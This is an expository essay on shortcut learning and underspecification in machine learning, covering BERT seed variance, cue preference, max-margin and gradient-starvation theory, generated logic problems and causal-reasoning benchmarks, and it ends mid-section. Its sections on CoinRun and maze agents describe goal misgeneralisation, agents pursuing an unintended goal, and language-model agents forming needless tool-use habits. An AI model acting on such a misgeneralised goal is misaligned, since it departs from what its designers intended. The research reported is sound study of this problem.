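In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained a hundred copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT. On the standard test, all hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions.

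In the training data, when a second sentence uses only words from the first, the first usually implies it. A model can exploit this pattern without using grammar. McCoy and colleagues therefore used a stress test with pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Their standard scores would not have revealed this difference.

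These pairs belong to the most variable of the stress test's six categories, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five. Even the best copies did not use grammar reliably, but later work suggests that the copies had found two different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an analysis by Juneja and colleagues, who compared the parameters of the hundred copies. The copies that did relatively well on the word-matching pairs lay in a different basin from the copies that failed. A basin is a region of parameter settings where the loss is low, and the loss is higher between one basin and another.

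D'Amour and colleagues also trained five BERTs from scratch with different seeds, then trained each one twenty times on the sentence task. Standard scores were again within about a point of one another. The seed of the original training also affected the stress-test results, so some of the differences were already there before the models were trained on the task. The researchers also tested for a shortcut with social consequences, which was matching "he" or "she" to occupations according to the share of women employed in them. On a task where a model decides whom a pronoun refers to, the hundred copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. Their tendency to use the shortcut varied much more, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

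Keeping the copy that scores best on held-out cases may not even improve the ordinary test result. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports training the smaller version of BERT a thousand times on a paraphrase task. The 15% of copies that scored highest on one held-out set were only 0.09% better than average on another set from the same source. For the larger version of BERT, the two scores were more closely related, so some random seeds did produce copies that were better at the ordinary task.

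### When every cue is equally good

In all these studies, the researchers had to infer from the results that several rules fitted the data. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this ambiguity in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In their training pictures of simple figures, colour, shape and scale each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could get every answer right by using any one of them. When they then showed the networks pictures in which the cues pointed to different labels, the networks' answers followed colour.

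The copies of BERT learned different rules, while these networks strongly tended to learn the same one. Both problems are underspecified because the data left the choice of rule open. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended feature, because every copy might be biased towards the same shortcut.

### Agents and the coin at the end of the level

The same thing can happen when a program learns from rewards instead of labels. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting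 the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal. The reward was for getting the coin in every level, so the failure did not come from the reward.

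In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment to test their company's own remedy. They trained an agent without the remedy on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the end, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that just kept moving right with random jumps. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters and didn't get stuck. The coin may still have had some influence, because the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

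The training levels fitted at least three rules (reach the coin, reach the wall, keep moving right), and two parts of the same agent learned different ones. One part chose actions and the other estimated future reward. The estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it got that far, although the estimated reward was highest just before the wall.

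Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze where the target was cheese. Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept heading for the top right corner until that area was quite large.

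They also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which fits the preference for colour in the experiment with simple figures. It isn't obvious that the agent made a mistake, because nothing in its training indicated whether the designers cared about lines or yellow things.

### Language-model agents that search for no reason

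Newer agents built on language models can use tools such as web search and code execution, and developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions, for which search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. They added an irrelevant tag to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. An agent could then earn the same reward by searching when a question needed facts or by searching when it saw the tag.

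Yang and colleagues gave the model mathematics problems with and without the tag to find out which rule it had learned. On one set of school problems, the share of search calls rose from 0.9% without the web-index tag to 40.1% with it. Accuracy barely changed (84.4% without the tag, 83.0% with it), so a test of the answers alone would have missed the habit almost entirely. But with a different tag, an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy on the same problems fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

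Counterexamples were less effective here than in CoinRun. When 20% of the questions with the formatting tag were mathematics problems, the tag still raised searches by 11.7 points on the harder of two mathematics sets, compared with 21.7 points when it appeared only on factual questions. The effect disappeared when the share of mathematics problems reached 30%. One likely reason for the difference from CoinRun is that an agent that misses the coin loses its reward, while an agent that searches needlessly can ignore the result and still answer correctly. Consistent with this explanation, the tags had almost no effect when Yang and colleagues had another language model judge each tool call and deducted half a point for every unnecessary one.

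Attaching programming-related tags to the mathematics problems did not produce a similar habit of running code on factual questions. During training, the agent had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. But skill with a tool can't be enough, because when they attached the programming tags to the factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. It also seems to matter whether a tag is already related to searching. They trained each version with only one seed, and as with the hundred copies of BERT, another seed might have given rather different results, so the ranking of the tags should be treated with caution.

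## Why training settles on the easier pattern

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learning method's inductive bias determines which of them the model learns. But training can produce a model that uses a shortcut even when the intended feature is clearly the better predictor. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the intended feature determines every label and the shortcut adds no information once the intended feature is known. One of their examples is deciding from a photograph whether a celebrity is blond, where the intended feature is hair colour and the shortcut is gender. A model could bring the loss close to zero by using the hair alone, yet models trained in the usual way also use gender.

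### An experiment with a perfect feature

Puli and colleagues reproduced the puzzle with artificial data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shortcut $z$ equals $y$ with probability $\rho$ and $-y$ otherwise. The model receives the list of $d$ numbers

$$x=(Bz,\;y,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{d-2})$$

where $B$ is the scale of the shortcut and each $\delta$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The second number is simply the label, so the data contain the answer in plain form. The model is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on everything else gets every case right.

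The experimenters set $B=10$ and $d=300$ and trained the model on 1,000 cases in which the shortcut was right 90% of the time. It reached 100% accuracy on these cases, with a final loss of around $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck. They then tested it on 1,000 new cases in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Accuracy was below 40% and remained worse than random guessing even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

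The model got about 90% of the new cases right when the shortcut pointed to the correct label, and about 30% when it didn't. It would therefore have scored about 84% on a test drawn from the same source as the training data, where a model using the intended feature would score 100%. The model learned the shortcut even though it matched the intended feature's accuracy only on the 1,000 training cases and was less accurate everywhere else.

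### Small weights and large margins

The explanation that Puli and colleagues offer starts from the loss. For two classes, cross-entropy takes the form

$$\ell=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y f(x)}\big)$$

and goes by the name of log-loss. Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the case, and $y f(x)$ is the margin, which measures how far the score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067 and a margin of 10 gives 0.000045, but no margin gives exactly zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights long after every case is right.

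As the weights grow, almost all the remaining loss comes from the cases with the smallest margins. Training gradually turns the weights towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the size of the weights. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear model and data that some linear rule can separate, this process tends towards the max-margin rule, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the rules that give every case a margin of at least 1.

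A preference for small weights also favors inputs with large values, because they need less weight to produce the same margin. With $B=10$, a margin of 1 takes a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut (0.01 when squared) and a weight of 1 on the intended feature. But the shortcut alone gets the counterexamples wrong, so a rule that uses it must handle them some other way.

Noise provides that other way. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, 30 of them counterexamples, with 10,000 noise values per case and $B=10$. A case's noise values distinguish it from the others. Squared and summed, they come to about 10,000, but multiplied by another case's noise values and summed, they come to roughly 0, give or take 100. Setting the noise weights to a case's own noise values times its label, divided by 10,000, raises that case's margin by about 1 and hardly affects any other case. The total squared weight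 is only $10{,}000/10{,}000^2=0.0001$, so memorising one case takes very little weight.

Now take the rule

$$w_z=0.16,\qquad w_y=0,\qquad w_\delta=\frac{3}{10{,}000}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{counterexamples}} y_i\,\delta_i$$

where $w_z$ is the weight on the shortcut, $w_y$ the weight on the intended feature and $w_\delta$ the list of weights on the noise. It ignores the intended feature completely. Its margins are roughly as follows, with the typical spread in brackets.

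| Cases | From the shortcut | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 training cases, shortcut right | +1.6 | 0 (0.16) | 1.6 |
| 30 training counterexamples | −1.6 | +3.0 (0.17) | 1.4 |
| New cases, shortcut right | +1.6 | 0 (0.16) | 1.6 |
| New counterexamples | −1.6 | 0 (0.16) | −1.6 |

The model classifies every training case correctly, and the smallest margins are near 1. In some draws one or two will be slightly below 1, and making all the weights a few per cent larger fixes this. The shortcut contributes $0.16^2=0.0256$ to the squared weight and the noise contributes $30\times 9/10{,}000=0.027$, so the total is about 0.05. Using the intended feature alone requires a squared weight of 1, about nineteen times as much.

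The rule gets the 30 training counterexamples right only because it has memorised their noise. New counterexamples have different noise, so the rule gets practically all of them wrong. It would still score about 97% on a test set from the same source as the training data.

The max-margin rule must rely more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, even though combining the intended feature with some memorising might lower the squared weight a rule needs. Puli and colleagues' proof includes a bound that covers such combinations. With these numbers, any separating rule that relies on the intended feature at least as much as on the shortcut needs a squared weight of about 0.07 or more, while the max-margin rule needs no more than about 0.05.

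Their theorem states this in general. Let $n$ be the number of training cases and $k$ the number of counterexamples among them. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that if

$$n>N_0,\qquad 0<k<\frac{n}{10},\qquad d\ge C_1\,k\ln(3n),\qquad B>C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

then, with probability at least $1-1/(3n)$, the max-margin rule has $Bw_z>w_y$. In words, the model relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if counterexamples are rare, the noise has enough dimensions to memorise them, and the shortcut has a large enough scale. Its accuracy on new counterexamples is then no better than guessing.

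The constants make the theorem much weaker than it looks. In the proof, $C_1$ is more than five million, so with 1,000 cases and one counterexample the guarantee begins at about 45 million dimensions. Neither the experiment with 300 dimensions nor the example above meets the conditions. Proofs of this kind often have very loose constants, and the experiment suggests that the real threshold is far lower. But a threshold does exist, since the model scored 100% on the test when the researchers used 200 dimensions instead of 300, even though it still gave the shortcut some weight.

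The usual remedy for memorising is weight decay, which penalises large weights. If the explanation is right, weight decay should be of limited use here, because a shortcut with a large scale needs only small weights, which the penalty favours. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty raised accuracy to only about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it.

### Predictivity and availability

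The scale $B$ is one way of making a feature easy to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature's availability as how easily a model can extract it from the input, and its predictivity as how reliably it indicates the label. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available and less predictive than the intended one.

To vary predictiveness and availability separately, the researchers generated each case from two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. The sign of the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time. They spread the two numbers over 100 inputs and multiplied each number by its own scale factor. The ratio of these factors set the features' relative availability. After training a network on 3,200 cases, they tested it on 900 combinations of the two numbers, including many in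 which the shortcut and the intended feature indicated different labels.

The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would sometimes have used the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the statistically optimal classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was less predictive than the other feature, networks still relied mainly on it if it was sufficiently more available. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the other feature, the bias grew as the researchers added layers.

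In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. The researchers drew a circle and a square in each picture and used their colours to encode the two features. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. The researchers also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. This fits the example of the cow on the beach, since pasture usually fills more of a picture than the cow does.

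A formula also describes the trade-off between a feature's scale, $a$, and its predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label. Let $\mu$ be the distance of the feature's class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. In a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged), the model is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu=1.28$ and one of 60% to $\mu=0.25$. The model is therefore more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 60% of the time than to an intended feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut's scale is a little more than five times as large. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so a small difference in $a\mu$ may have very little effect in practice.

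In the same analysis, a purely linear network has no availability bias, and the linear models in the experiments had little. Yet Puli and colleagues' linear model failed badly. The likely reason for the difference is that the two classes overlap in Hermann and colleagues' data. When both features are right 90% of the time, even the best rule gets only about 92% of cases right. Log-loss then has a definite minimum, where a feature's scale doesn't affect the predictions because a feature ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. Log-loss has no such minimum on Puli and colleagues' data, which contain hundreds of noise values that a model can use to memorise the exceptions. So linear models aren't always safe, and a lot depends on whether they can fit every training case.

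### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Earlier research had described the preference for easy features in two narrower ways. One was simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules. Many researchers had credited this bias with the good performance of neural networks on new data, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examined the harm it can do. In one of the paper's examples, where the task is to tell white swans from bears, a simple rule based on colour works except on polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape works nearly always.

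"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary it needs, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. If positive cases have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative cases from −1 to −0.1, one cut at zero separates them. If the two classes occupy five alternating bands, four cuts are needed. One of the paper's data sets had 50 features, one of the simple kind and 49 with five bands each, and every feature predicted the label perfectly.

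To find out which features a network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the cases, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together made no difference. They found the same with pictures that had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks relied only on the digit. Networks still relied on the simple feature alone when the researchers added noise to it. With the noise, a single cut on that feature could get at most 95% of cases right, while each of the other features still allowed 100%.

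*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that found it in untrained networks with random weights and attributed it to units such as ReLU. If that is right, gradient descent is not the only source.

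Gradient starvation concerns what happens during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory. With log-loss, the influence of a case on the next adjustment is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is its margin. At a margin of 0 this is 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Once the green background gives a photograph of a cow a margin of 5, the photograph has almost no further effect on what the network learns about the animal's shape.

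Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with two curved, interlocking classes of points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Then they moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and several other common techniques did not restore the curved boundary. The researchers point out that ignoring weaker features helps prevent overfitting if the dominant one stays reliable.

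They also proved that, under certain assumptions, strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to another. Puli and colleagues object that the proof assumes that any two cases are nearly unrelated, which is far from true of their own data, where cases with the same label share large values. This criticism of the theorem is fair, but it doesn't show that starvation is absent from those data.

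A bigger gap in the starvation account is that it doesn't explain why counterexamples sometimes fail to correct the network. If the network relies on the background, a picture of a cow on sand has a negative margin, so its influence is close to the maximum and the network should learn about shape from it. Puli and colleagues' explanation is that the network can memorise the picture instead.

### Parameters, data or loss

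Puli and colleagues contrast their explanation with two others. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020), among others, point to overparameterisation, which means that a model has more parameters than training cases. This cannot be the whole cause, because the linear model failed with only 300 weights for 1,000 cases. Puli and colleagues add that in the setting Sagawa and colleagues analysed, the shortcut carries information that the intended feature lacks, so even the best rule would use the shortcut.

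Model size still seems to matter, because the same model succeeded with 200 dimensions. About 100 of the 1,000 training cases were counterexamples, and the theorem's condition depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of counterexamples (apart from a logarithm), not relative to all cases. So a model can have far fewer parameters than cases and still have enough to memorise the exceptions.

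Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) look for the cause in the data. They describe geometric properties of a training set, which they call skews, that lead a max-margin rule to put some weight on the shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. On their account, a model will stop using the shortcut if developers remove the skew. Puli and colleagues accept much of this but say that some weight on the shortcut isn't enough to make a model fail. Their example is the model with 200 dimensions, which used the shortcut a little and still got everything right.

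If the loss is responsible, changing it should help even with the same data and the same model. Puli and colleagues tried losses that discourage very large margins, and the linear model's accuracy on the reversed test rose from below 40% to about 100%. This is good evidence because they changed only the loss. But keeping the ordinary loss and reducing the number of dimensions to 200 also solved the problem. The failure seems to require four conditions together: rare counterexamples, an easy shortcut, enough capacity to memorise examples, and a loss that rewards ever larger margins. The three explanations emphasise different conditions, and none of them rules out the others.

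### When every case is new

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training in which every case is new, so memorising cannot explain what the model learns. Each case is a list of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). Neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases.

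They proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Early in training, the weights on both features grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut has a head start because it is directly correlated with the label. Then gradient starvation sets in. As the shortcut gives most cases a large margin, those cases have less influence on training, and the intended feature practically stops growing. If $\lambda$ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary cases and 0% on counterexamples, after enough training to have learned XOR if there had been no shortcut.

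"Small enough" here means that the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. If the share stays fixed, things look more hopeful. Suppose the shortcut gives ordinary cases a margin of $m$ and counterexamples a margin of $-m$. The two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions, and the pushes balance when

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{m}}=\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad\text{that is, at}\qquad m=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

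The shortcut stops growing there, but both groups still push the intended feature in the same direction. In a simplified model of a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the intended feature then grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)m$ until it overtakes the shortcut. The rate is 0.40 with 10% counterexamples and 0.09 with 1%, or about a quarter as fast.

Their simulations of a whole network agree with this. When counterexamples were common enough, several of the ten hidden units began to pick up XOR after about 500 steps. The network never entirely lost the shortcut, and different units became responsible for the two features. There is no full proof for this case yet, but the simulations suggest that the counterexamples in a steady supply of new cases can eventually teach the intended feature, whereas 50,000 passes through the same 1,000 cases did not.

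Two other theories from 2026 also address the order of learning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that the shortcut grows faster at first if it is strong enough relative to the intended feature. Li and colleagues use game theory, treating the training cases as players that reinforce either a "shortcut" part of the network or a "core" part. They conclude that gradient descent on the whole training set ends up favouring the shortcut, while descent on small random batches favours the intended feature.

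Li and colleagues support this with an experiment on coloured digits, in which the network had to tell digits below five from the rest and could use colour as a shortcut. It learned the colour quickly and the digits only later, and smaller batches reduced its bias. Random noise in the pictures increased the bias, which is consistent with what Puli and colleagues found about noise. However, the theory assumes that separate parts of the network for the two features already exist early in training, and it uses squared error instead of log-loss. Batch size may explain why the theory seems to conflict with the result of LaBonte and Muthukumar, who also use random batches. Their proof needs very large batches, and their simulations used 5,000 cases at a time, so the random variation that Li and colleagues rely on would have been small.

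### From linear models to deep networks

The max-margin theorem is about linear models, but some direct evidence shows the same failure in networks. Puli and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 cases of their artificial data, this time with 100 dimensions. It got every training case right but scored below 40% on the reversed test, even after 40,000 passes. However, the network has about 20,000 weights, so this experiment doesn't repeat the finding that a model with fewer parameters than cases can fail.

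The failure may have a slightly different cause in deep networks. In a linear model, a case's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by the size of the weights, so for a given margin, smaller weights mean a wider gap between the classes. In a network with several layers, small weights don't guarantee a wide gap. The networks of Shah and colleagues learned a straight boundary close to the cases, although a bent one that used all the features would have left a wider gap. We therefore can't assume that a deep network will find the max-margin rule for the raw inputs.

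The theorem also describes the limit that training approaches if it continues indefinitely, but in practice training stops much sooner. Puli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for up to 20 passes on the celebrity photographs. With the ordinary loss, its accuracy on the group where it did worst varied by more than 20 points depending on training step size and weight decay strength. The best version came from the thirteenth pass, when the loss was still about 0.4 for both ordinary cases and counterexamples. They suggest that large steps had kept the margins from growing. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the early phase of training, when availability and simplicity count most, may matter more for practical models than the limit does.

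In real data, the intended feature also rarely predicts every label correctly. Puli and colleagues examined the celebrity photographs that a model had got wrong and found blond people labelled as not blond. In another of their data sets, some online comments are too ambiguous for any feature to settle whether they are toxic. The altered losses still improved the results on both data sets, so the margin explanation probably captures part of what happens in large networks. It is still unknown how large a part, because the most complete proof for a nonlinear network, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, covers only one hidden layer and a single artificial task.

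## Experiments in which the data contained no errors

When some labels are wrong, as in the celebrity photographs, it is hard to tell how much of a model's failure comes from the data. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program that generates the data and labels each case by a rule they chose. Every label is then correct, and the researchers know what the intended feature is. They can also change how the program picks the cases without changing the rule. If a model passes a same-source test but fails on cases picked in another way, wrong labels can't be the reason.

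Puli and colleagues used artificial data that contained no errors, but the rule the model had to learn was only to copy one number. Other researchers have used tasks that take several steps to solve.

### Logic problems about Alice

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic problems about a person named Alice. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules ("if smart, evil"), then asks whether another statement about her follows. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and each rule has one to three conditions. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer.

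A procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies every rule whose conditions are all among the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it finds no new facts. Suppose B and C are facts, and the rules are "if B, then E", "if B and C, then F" and "if A and B, then D". The first pass adds E and F. The procedure never adds D, because A is not a fact and no rule concludes it. The depth of a problem is roughly the number of passes it needs, and the experiment used depths from 0 to 6.

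Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT could represent this procedure. A BERT with $n$ layers has parameter settings that solve every problem up to depth $n-2$. One layer sorts the text into facts and rules, and each of the others carries out a pass of forward chaining. They set the parameters of a twelve-layer version by hand, and it solved every problem up to depth 10, so if a trained BERT failed on these problems, lack of capacity would not be the reason.

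They then generated problems in two ways. In rules-first sampling, the program draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows. In labels-first sampling, it first chooses at random which statements will be true, then draws facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any problem in the class. With each method, they generated 560,000 problems, 80,000 per depth, and kept some for testing. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

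| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

On rules-first problems of depth 2, which take only two passes, the model trained on labels-first problems scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The other model did much better on short proofs, so it may have learned something close to forward chaining for those and something else for long ones.

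Training on both kinds together didn't solve the problem. The resulting model scored at least 95.6% at every depth on new problems from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted labels-first sampling slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and the model's accuracy at depth 6 dropped to 55.2%.

A model that had learned forward chaining would have passed both tests, because forward chaining works equally well on every problem in the class. The failure could still be called one of coverage. Both methods can produce any problem in the class, but 560,000 problems are a tiny fraction of those possible, and a rules-first sample may contain very few of the sort that labels-first sampling produces all the time.

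### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Zhang and colleagues found that one can often guess whether a statement is provable by counting the rules. Adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable, but it may make an unprovable one provable, so with the same facts, a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules.

A tiny version of the task shows how strong this can be. Suppose A is a fact, and the question is whether Q follows. The three adjectives A, B and Q allow six possible rules with a single condition. Q follows if the problem includes "if A, Q", or both "if A, B" and "if B, Q". The table counts the possible sets of rules.

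| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sets | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Sets from which Q follows | 1 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Share | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a model that answers "no" when there are one or two rules and "yes" when there are more will be right 82.5% of the time without using the rules' content.

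In the rules-first sample, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. This pattern comes from the logic itself rather than from anyone's mistake, so any sample will have it unless somebody deliberately removes it. But the exact relation depends on how one picks the problems, so a model that relies on it can fail on another sample.

Other counts also help predict the answer. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes". Among those that also had exactly 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% did.

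To find out whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced sample in which "yes" and "no" were about equally common for every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on ordinary rules-first problems fell from 95.5% on ordinary problems to 88.3% on balanced ones. The balanced problems are a little harder, since even a model trained on them did 2.6 points worse on them than on ordinary ones, but that doesn't account for the whole drop. On labels-first problems of depth 6, the model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on ordinary ones.

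So BERT did use the number of rules, and this did some harm. But 68.1% is still poor. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to other patterns of the same sort, which they think are too numerous to remove together. That seems likely, although they retrained the model with only this one pattern removed.

### Newer models on generated problems

BERT answers immediately, whereas many newer language models write out intermediate steps first. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied the same two kinds of problem with a small network of a newer design. They noticed that in rules-first data balanced in the earlier way, forward chaining tends to stop sooner when the answer is "no", which gives a model another clue to the answer.

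Vompa and Tammet corrected for this and also added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. The pairs cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. They then trained networks on rules-first problems with every combination of several changes and tested them on labels-first problems.

When the network had to answer immediately, the pairs alone made no clear difference on problems of the size used in training (−0.6 points, give or take 7.8). Training the same network to write out the proof as well as answer directly added 18.9 points on average, and the pairs then added another 7.1. Letting the network take in the whole problem at once instead of from left to right added 8.4, probably because the order of the rules then mattered less. On problems both larger and deeper than those in training, however, the pairs added 7.8 points with or without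 the written proofs.

Writing out the steps doesn't reliably help a model solve longer problems than it was trained on. Vompa and Tammet found it necessary for proofs deeper than those in training. But in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), on a different task, models that wrote out their steps did well on problems within the training range but worst on longer ones, where models that kept their intermediate results as internal numbers instead of words did best. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that training on deeper logic problems extends the depth a model can handle, but accuracy falls to chance at about three times the training depth. A general procedure has no such limit in principle, although small errors at each step would also add up over a long proof.

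The most recent evidence on large commercial models comes from questions about cause and effect. CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates such questions and computes their yes-or-no answers from a formal theory. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on nearly 10,000 new CLadder questions. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 94.7% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5%.

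A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using superficial features such as the length of the question, a few of its numbers and certain phrases. In one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect", and the random forest got all of these right. When Clarke and colleagues deleted numbers that the calculation needs, leading language models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark by other researchers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

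Clarke and colleagues think the models had most likely been trained on CLadder questions and had learned patterns in how the program generates them. They couldn't check this, because the training data are secret, and some of their results fit the explanation poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% of the "affects" questions right, although that pattern is about the easiest to learn. On another type of question, the random forest scored at chance but GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%, so the superficial features that Clarke and colleagues identified can't explain GPT-5.5's score. Oddly, the random forest also scored 79.1% on CounterBench after training only on CLadder, while every commercial model scored near 50%. It is therefore still unclear what the commercial models rely on. But because superficial features are enough to score 87% on CLadder, a high score on it is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

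### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

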